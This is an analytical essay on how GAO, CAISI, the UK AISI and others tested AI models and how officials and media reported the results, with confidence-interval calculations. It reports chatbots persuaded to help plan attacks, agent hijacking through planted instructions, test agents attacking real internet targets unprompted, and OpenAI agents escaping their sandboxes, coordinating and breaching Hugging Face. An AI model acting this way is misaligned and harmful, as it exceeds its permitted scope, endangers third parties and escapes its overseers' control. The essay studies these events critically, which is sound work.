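One verified success is enough to establish that a leading chatbot can give usable help with planning an attack. More trials add little, so the quality of the check matters most. The bomb squad commander's opinion is stronger evidence than another dozen unchecked plans would be. Because GAO tested each of the four most used platforms, it can make this claim about each of them as they were in spring 2026.

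A rate or a comparison needs much more:

| Claim | What would support it | What GAO had |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: "this can happen" | One success that experts have checked | One for each of four platforms |
| Rate: "this happens in a given share of attempts" | Many attempts of the same kind | One attempt per platform |
| Comparison: "platform A is safer than platform B" | Repeated attempts at the same task on both | One attempt per platform, at different tasks |
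| Uplift: "AI is faster than the internet alone" | The same task with and without AI | No attempts without AI |

Four successes in four attempts sound like a rate of 100%. To find the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a statistician looks for the success rate $p$ at which four successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^4 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.40$$

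Even if the four tests had been independent attempts at the same task, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. But the same agency ran all four, so a method that worked on one platform was likely to work on the next, and the four successes provide less information than four unrelated ones would. The platforms and tasks also differed. Each platform had one success in one attempt, for which the same calculation gives a lower limit of only 2.5%.

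Anthropic made a similar objection, and GAO accepted it. The agency agreed that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare the platforms. GAO assigned tasks at random, which kept it from choosing the task that would make a platform look worst, but with two platforms per task, random assignment could not make the results comparable. Even if one platform always failed and another never did, GAO would have needed at least four attempts at the same task on each to show a statistically significant difference. To reliably detect a realistic difference, such as rates of 90% and 60%, it would have needed about 30 attempts on each.

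The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed. FedScoop reports that the company judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules about 1% of the time in a test that GAO counted as a complete success. Walsh described a similar breakdown from a company he didn't name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and others were redirected towards something less harmful.

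Both counts can be right. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a user who made 325 requests would have a 96% chance of getting at least one. To bring that down to about 3%, the company would have to cut the chance per request to 1 in 10,000. These figures are rough because real requests build on each other. Still, a low failure rate per response offers little protection against someone who can keep trying for 12 hours. An official who hears "the safeguards work 99% of the time" should ask how many tries an attacker gets.

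Some tests of chatbots are better suited to measuring rates. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes one from late 2025 by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Testers posed as users planning shootings, assassinations and bombings. About 75% of all responses gave "actionable assistance", with the highest rates at 97% for Meta AI and 100% for Perplexity. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, compared with an average of 12% for all the chatbots. Such a study can compare platforms in a way that GAO's cannot, but GAO's has the advantage that experts judged whether the information would work.

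### The companies' replies

Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can get harmful content from a chatbot by lying about why they want it, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable, and GAO could meet it privately without helping attackers.

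All four companies said that they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It replayed the old requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The model also refused the requests that had led to the three responses that broke the company's rules. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these results. A replay is also an easier test than the original, because its requests are fixed, whereas GAO's investigators evidently changed theirs after a refusal. GAO could check the improvements better by repeating its covert tests on the new models.

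SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that GAO had used paid accounts in the United States, and that the company treats these as lower risk than free or foreign accounts when moderating. Its safeguards may therefore be stricter for other users. But an attacker in the United States can pay for an account, so the test conditions were realistic for the threat Hassan had asked about.

### From GAO's findings to the senator's statement

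Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, said on the day of the release that less than 12 hours with a chatbot would be enough for a terrorist to "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. The 12-hour figure came from GAO, but GAO had measured it with professional investigators and warned that it could vary with the user's experience.

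She also said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that, if Congress did not act, a major attack planned with AI was "a question of when – not if". The first statement fairly describes what GAO found about the safeguards. The second is a forecast, and GAO did not measure how many people want to carry out such an attack or how often they would complete the remaining steps.

GAO's own conclusion was also strong. It wrote that if its investigators had been malicious actors and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy. The word "could" limits this to a claim that such harm was possible, but the same sentence describes the plans as "generated by AI", which leaves out the investigators' part in assembling them. Walsh went further in a video that GAO released with the report. According to FedScoop, he mentioned the film *The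 Terminator* and called today's technology "a step before that". Walsh himself told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us", and the four tests of whether chatbots give out information are no evidence about machines that act against people.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) is the headline closest to the evidence. It says that someone used the models, that this was a test and that there were safeguards. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) attributes whole plans to the platforms. CBS News' headline says the platforms planned an attack "when asked to", which suggests that they complied at once, but its article explains that one refused at first. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) implies that the models had to meet a standard, but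 GAO had not set one.

Few readers would have learned about the limits GAO had accepted. MeriTalk and IBTimes UK reported them, but CBS News quoted the 61-page report at length without mentioning the number of trials. One sentence could have covered both the result and its limits: "In one test of each of the four most used chatbots, government investigators got past the safeguards and obtained information useful for an attack, but the tests cannot show how often this would happen or whether AI was faster than the internet."

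GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products rather than a federal agency. Hassan plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a law to require more rigorous testing. The existence claim is enough to justify both, since it shows that Congress cannot assume the safeguards hold. But it would not help Congress judge whether such a law had worked, which would require measuring how often the safeguards fail before and after the law, with enough attempts to detect a change.

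### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

CAISI set out to compare models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for tests of leading Chinese models' capabilities and their alignment with state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* explains. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek that September. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks to test three DeepSeek models and four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss.

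CAISI's main results concerned five subjects:

| Subject | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cybersecurity | Fewer tasks solved | Over 20% more tasks solved |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey planted instructions | Average of the leading models |
| Malicious requests, with a common technique for defeating safeguards | R1-0528 complied with 94% | Complied with 8% |
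| Cost of similar performance | V3.1, the best DeepSeek model | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese | Scored 2–3% |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. In a simulated environment, the agents that CAISI hijacked sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole passwords.

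NIST announced the hijacking result as a ratio and the result on malicious requests as two rates, 94% and 8%. The rates are more useful because, as with the invented Model K, a ratio alone doesn't show how large the risk is. Readers who want a ratio can calculate it from the rates, and here it is also about 12.

The ratio for political narratives leaves out more detail. The announcement said that DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" misleading narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for V3.1, which show that the ratio depends on the language. In English, V3.1's rate was 5%, compared with 2–3% for the American models, or about twice as high. In Chinese, it was four to six times as high. An American official would probably care most about the English percentages, which sound much less alarming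 than "four times".

In a later evaluation that refers back to the DeepSeek report for its method, NIST defines the score as the average share of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. A score of 5% therefore does not mean that one answer in twenty is propaganda. The score is easy to misread as a count of answers, as in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), which wrote of four times as many misleading responses.

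### How the choice of rivals affected the result

The cost finding rests on a single comparison, between DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 mini. According to *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, from the security news site Daily Security Review, CAISI explained why it chose a smaller American model and acknowledged that the cost comparison had limits. The choice is reasonable, because a buyer who wants to know what it costs to get a job done should compare models that perform about equally well, whatever their size. TechRepublic adds that DeepSeek's list prices looked low, but that retries and extra steps raised the bill.

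The result still supports only the narrow conclusion that one American model did similar work for less money, not that American models in general are cheaper. An average saving of 35% can also include some tasks on which DeepSeek cost less. And DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so the cost depends on who runs them.

The security results are also hard to interpret because only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. If DeepSeek does worse than the American average, the cause could be weak safety training at DeepSeek or something that open-weight models tend to share. Comparing DeepSeek directly with gpt-oss would better separate these explanations, and CAISI could have put that comparison first in its announcement.

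In CAISI's defence, it based its security headlines on R1-0528, which it called DeepSeek's most secure model, and that choice favoured DeepSeek. R1-0528 was a few months older than GPT-5, but the newer V3.1 was less secure, so using it instead would have made DeepSeek look worse. The gap between 94% and 8% would probably also remain under any reasonable change in the group of rivals.

The comparison is less informative about how safe the American models are in themselves. They complied with 8% of malicious requests under one common technique. If a user made 50 such requests and each had an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be over 98%. This is consistent with GAO's finding the following spring that all four American chatbots eventually complied when investigators persisted. A model can be much safer than DeepSeek and still be unsafe against a determined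 user, and a minister who had read only CAISI's announcement would have been unprepared for GAO's.

The political test is also one-sided. It used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site, and scored the answers against the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. It can show that DeepSeek repeats those narratives more often, which is the question the Action Plan had raised. But because the questions did not test for any other government's favoured narratives, the results can't establish that DeepSeek is more politically biased overall.

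### "American AI dominates"

In a statement quoted in BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the evaluation that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek was the only foreign company CAISI had tested, so the results provide no evidence about French or Canadian models and little about those of other Chinese developers.

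NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a one-sentence notice to subscribers, stays closer to the tests but groups very different findings together when it says that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The security gap was very large, but the cost finding came from comparing one pair of models. On adoption, the evaluation's most striking figure was a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025, which points the other way. DeepSeek could still have had fewer users than its American rivals, but a government worried about the spread of an insecure product would want to hear about the growth first.

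CAISI's position in government makes this kind of summary more likely. It is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements with American developers for access to their models. This doesn't mean that its scientists altered a score, and the largest gaps are hard to explain away. But the official who announced the results had an interest in American models doing better. GAO works for Congress and had no stake in which chatbot did better, although the senator who requested its report had a policy to promote.

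### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, and its later statements are more specific. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, when tested in Chinese, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528. Kimi's score was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, and it warned beside the chart that the scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. Without that warning, a reader might have compared Kimi's 26% with V3.1's earlier 12% and concluded that Chinese models were becoming more censored.

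For DeepSeek V4, CAISI expressed the gap in time. NIST reports that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. This is easier to understand than a difference in benchmark points, and it gives a different impression from "trailing far behind". How large a gap in ability this represents depends on how fast AI improves. If abilities doubled every four to seven months, as METR's time horizon has, an eight-month lead would mean a two- to fourfold difference. The length of the lead may be more useful to an official considering export controls, since it suggests how soon a dangerous ability in an American model could appear in a Chinese one.

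CAISI also reported that it ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including those for the length and randomness of answers, which most published AI results leave out. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the hardest part of GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, to rule out errors in its set-up. These steps matter when a government tests a foreign rival's model, because they address the suspicion that the testers made it look worse than it is.

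In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. But GLM-5.2 appeared "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models against hijacking and attempts to defeat its safeguards. A general claim about Chinese AI would have hidden this difference between GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models.

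CAISI added that these tests cover only attacks through prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however robust. The same limit applies to the 94% for DeepSeek in 2025. If DeepSeek had cut that figure to 8%, ordinary users would have been safer, but a capable attacker could still have downloaded a model and removed the safeguards.

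## AISI's reports on Claude Mythos: publishing within days or weeks

AISI reports on new models much faster than GAO did. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) explains that the company held the model back from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. By 15 April, British ministers were citing AISI's tests of the model. AISI reported on a newer version in May and on unexpected behaviour by a later model, Mythos 5, in August.

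### Three finishes in ten, then six

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. These challenges test single skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many linked steps. A range called The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

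AISI cautioned that it had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. It also noted that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

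AISI was just as careful in interpreting a failure. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control systems of an industrial site. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI published its next results on 13 May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (date inferred from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

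The Decoder covered both posts but kept different amounts of detail. Its April headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, included the most important condition, that the networks were weakly defended. The key points below it gave the 3 in 10 success rate and mentioned the absence of defenders. Its May headline, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, omitted the number of attempts. "All" referred to two ranges, and the model failed 11 of its 20 attempts at them.

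### What ten attempts can show

Going from 3 finishes to 6 looks like a doubling in a month. With ten attempts each, the true success rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 3 finishes in 10 runs from the rate $p_L$ at which 3 or more finishes would happen only 2.5% of the time to the rate $p_U$ at which 3 or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

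The same method gives these intervals for The Last Ones:

| Model | Finishes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The two intervals for Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test compares the versions directly. It takes the 9 finishes in 20 attempts as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability that the older version gets 3 or fewer of the 9 is

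$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}=\frac{31{,}060}{167{,}960}\approx 0.185$$

An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, and counting both gives p ≈ 0.37. The newer version would have needed 9 finishes for a statistically significant improvement. To reliably detect a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed more than 40 attempts with each version. AISI had other evidence of improvement, since the newer version finished Cooling Tower and the older one had not.

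The most important claim in April was that a model had taken over the simulated network from start to finish. Like GAO's, this was a claim about existence, and three finishes were plenty to support it. There is also decent evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this than its predecessors. AISI had given six earlier models 40 attempts between them with the same computing budget, and none had finished. If all seven models had been equally able, the chance that all three finishes would fall among Mythos Preview's 10 of the 50 attempts is about 0.6%. Against Opus 4.6 alone, the difference of three finishes to none could easily be luck (p = 0.21), although Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average.

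An official could write: "A new AI model has taken over a simulated company network with no defenders, which no earlier model had done. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts." A month later the official could replace the last sentence with "A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, but ten attempts are too few to show how much it improved."

At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. But this applies only if failed attempts have no consequences, as in AISI's simulation. In a defended network, a failed attempt may alert defenders who could stop the next one, so the lack of defenders in the simulation limits the result more seriously than the small sample does.

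### From eight months to 4.7

AISI also estimates how fast cyber ability is growing, using a time horizon like METR's but measured on cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. It explains one such result as meaning that, with a set computing limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, which means it grew 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, its internal estimate for the period since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly 6 times a year. Most of that period had already passed by November, so the revision probably reflects better data on the same months as well as faster progress.

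Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend. AISI wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether they had begun a new trend. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five. AISI therefore knows that these models can do its hardest tasks, but not how much harder the tasks could get before the models began to fail.

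The computing limit has the opposite effect and understates what the models can do. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, however, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

The 4.7-month doubling time does not depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range doesn't cover errors in the task lengths, and AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, which is useful support because those tasks are different from its own.

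### What ministers and regulators did with the results

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, quickly used AISI's findings in their open letter to business leaders of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They added that, in AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months previously.

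The ministers' second claim is less precise than anything AISI published. It refers to capabilities in general, whereas AISI had measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete at one success rate. The ministers also gave a doubling time of 4 months, while AISI's February estimate was 4.7. This raises the implied growth from about 6 times a year to 8. They may have rounded the figure or had a newer one. Businesses could not check it because AISI did not publish its estimate until four weeks later, when it warned that the trend was unclear. The letter also doesn't mention that the simulated networks had no defenders.

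In this case the loose wording did little harm. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under a basic security scheme and follow official guidance. AISI recommended much the same steps, which are worth taking whether abilities double in four months or eight. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to AISI's evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, so her readers could at least find the caveats there.

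The financial authorities were blunter. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued a joint statement on Friday 15 May, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the text on the FCA website, they told firms that current models' cyber capabilities are "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They did not name AISI or any other source for this claim, and AISI's two posts do not establish it. The posts estimate how long a person would need to complete The Last Ones, but not how often skilled people finish it, and the newest Mythos Preview failed in 4 of 10 attempts. The authorities said they were setting no new requirements.

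The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, endorsed that statement at its June meeting. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) uses firmer wording in the headline judgements at the front than in the body. In the body, the committee agreed that AI "could" increase the speed, scale and sophistication of malicious cyber activity, but in the headline judgements it wrote that AI "will" increase the sophistication and impact of attacks.

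The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, gave the most careful official account. In April he had remarked that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", quoted in The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and wrote that success in simulations does not, alone, show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. He added that the models are costly to run at scale and that only trusted partners had the most powerful versions, but warned that these limits might not last. He was answering detailed questions from the chair and had seven pages to do so, more room than a notice to firms allows.

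### What stayed private

Officials and companies discussed the same models in private, and the public learned very little of what they said. In mid-April the Bank of England planned to raise Mythos with banks, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). After the meeting on 22 April, an industry group said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Bailey later told Parliament that he could not disclose what supervisors knew about individual firms. This secrecy is sensible because a list of badly prepared banks would help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the group's claim.

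In Washington, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on 23 April. Axios learned of the briefings from a committee aide, who said they covered the companies' recent models, the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. No test results from either briefing became public. The Axios article also quotes two members of Congress who were alarmed by the separate demonstration of AI without safeguards described in the previous section, though a hurried reader could think they were reacting to secret evidence about Mythos.

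A developer that briefs officials may also want something from them. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up for its model GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic held another closed briefing for the House committee in May. The questions CyberScoop learned of were about America's lead in computing power and whether federal agencies were using Mythos.

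Nobody outside the briefings can say whether the staff heard confidence intervals or only headline scores. A classified briefing can include details too dangerous to publish, so the staff may have been better informed than any reader of AISI's posts. But they heard each company's account of its own product, and no outside expert could object afterwards. AISI's public note was useful to legislators partly because they could compare it with what a company had told them.

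### Nineteen actions in ten runs

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. Agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, although nobody had told them to. AISI's *Incident Report* came out on 4 August, a week later. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Its post gives enough detail to work out the split by model:

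| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

An official could truthfully report 19 actions, 8% of runs, or 21% of one model's runs. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would wrongly give 16%, twice the real share of runs. The 8% is more useful than the 19 to a reader who wants to know how often a run goes wrong, but it averages over very different models. It would have been lower if AISI had included more runs of the five models that took none of these actions.

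The exact 95% interval for 10 in 122 is about 4% to 15%, but this is too narrow because the runs were not independent. AISI explains that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and that later agents found and used material an earlier one had left. The evidence is closer to one serious episode with a few related ones than to 19 separate events.

News coverage mostly used the count of 19 actions. Constellation Research used it in the headline *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, though the article also quotes AISI's 10 runs out of 122. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) leaves the number out of its headline but opens its account of AISI's findings with the 19 actions. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’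 cyber attacks by AI agents* also gives the 19 only in the article. Scientific American gave the numbers of actions, runs and models together, and explained that the agents had not broken out of AISI's sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems.

These actions were "unprompted" in that no one had asked for them, but AISI's set-up made them easier. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI acknowledged all this and wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agents knew that they were acting in the real world. It reported that the most serious attempts had failed and that it had found no real-world harm. Its main conclusion, that the behaviour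 was "possible, sustained, and new", was again a claim that the behaviour exists, which ten runs are enough to support.

AISI was reporting on its own mistakes as well as on two companies' models. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and said it would ask METR to review the incident independently. Publishing before that review let other testers tighten their controls within days, while OpenAI was still investigating the July intrusion at Hugging Face. It also meant that the first account governments read came from AISI, the organisation whose own conduct was to be reviewed.

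### Fast notes and slower reviews

AISI also publishes the Frontier AI Trends Report, which takes longer to produce. The first edition appeared in December 2025 and drew on about two years of tests of more than 30 models, in subjects from biology to safeguards. Readers can use it to see whether a result fits a longer pattern, which they cannot tell from a note on one model with ten attempts. But the report put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, and two months later AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

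The May post falls between the two. In it, AISI compared new results from two models with its own earlier estimates and METR's, and listed the reasons for doubt. Epoch AI's review in June was broader, compiling all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Researchers can weigh that argument in a review like Epoch's, but Epoch's came two months after Kendall and Jarvis had written to businesses. A government that has to warn companies in the week of a launch will have only the fast note, so that note needs to include its caveats in the sentences ministers are likely to copy.

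### Losing access to new models

Publishing within days depends on getting models before release, which developers allow AISI to do under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 that access came into doubt. Politico reported, and a British official confirmed to Bloomberg, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's headline, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, presents this request for prior review as an order to withhold. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

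The earlier case is better documented. In a letter published in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He named only a Google model, but the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not show that AISI had Mythos 5.1 or OpenAI's newest model. The Indian Express also quotes him as very confident that AISI "will be able to" test the latest generation, which sounds less settled than his announcement. Until AISI says which models it has received, a missing report could mean that a model caused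 no concern, that AISI has not finished testing it, or that AISI never had it. AISI could remove this doubt without revealing any results by listing the models it has tested and the models it was refused.

AISI was still drawing on pre-release tests at the end of the year. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warned in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had met a simpler version of the problem in July, when the alert came from general network security because nobody had built a monitor for the agents themselves.

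## The Hugging Face intrusion and the United Nations panel's report on it

In July 2026, the same month as AISI's incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had set the agents a hard series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than in its public products, and had meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. No human directed the agents' individual steps. They got out, shared their discoveries with each other and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached internal credentials and five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and OpenAI noticed only on 19 July.

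### Four accounts in ten weeks

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, therefore described a single agent of unstated origin. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It called its findings preliminary and added dated updates the following week.

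Two longer reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's had 37 pages, and the one by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose preliminary report had appeared in July, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September.

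METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not one or two as people had earlier assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Dubach argues that correcting earlier accounts is not a failure as long as the corrections are dated, because readers can then see what an organisation knew and when.

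A later disclosure can also change the meaning of an earlier true statement. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant those observations were. A legislator who read only the July statement would have had no reason to ask about the period between late May and early July.

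### What each author could examine

| Account | Evidence available to the authors | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | About 17,600 agent actions recovered from the intrusion | 9–13 July |
| OpenAI, August | Its own logs, training records and the agents' written reasoning, with outside security advisers | May to July |
| METR and Redwood, August | OpenAI's records, but not the main model | Mostly 7–13 July |
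| UN panel, September | Both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | May to July |

Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, according to their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates they would examine. It planned for two days of work, then invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

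The researchers could not question the internal research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had too little time to read the records themselves, so they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, a model that had played a minor part in the intrusion. In one case, the analysing agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The researchers found no specific evidence that either agent had done this intentionally.

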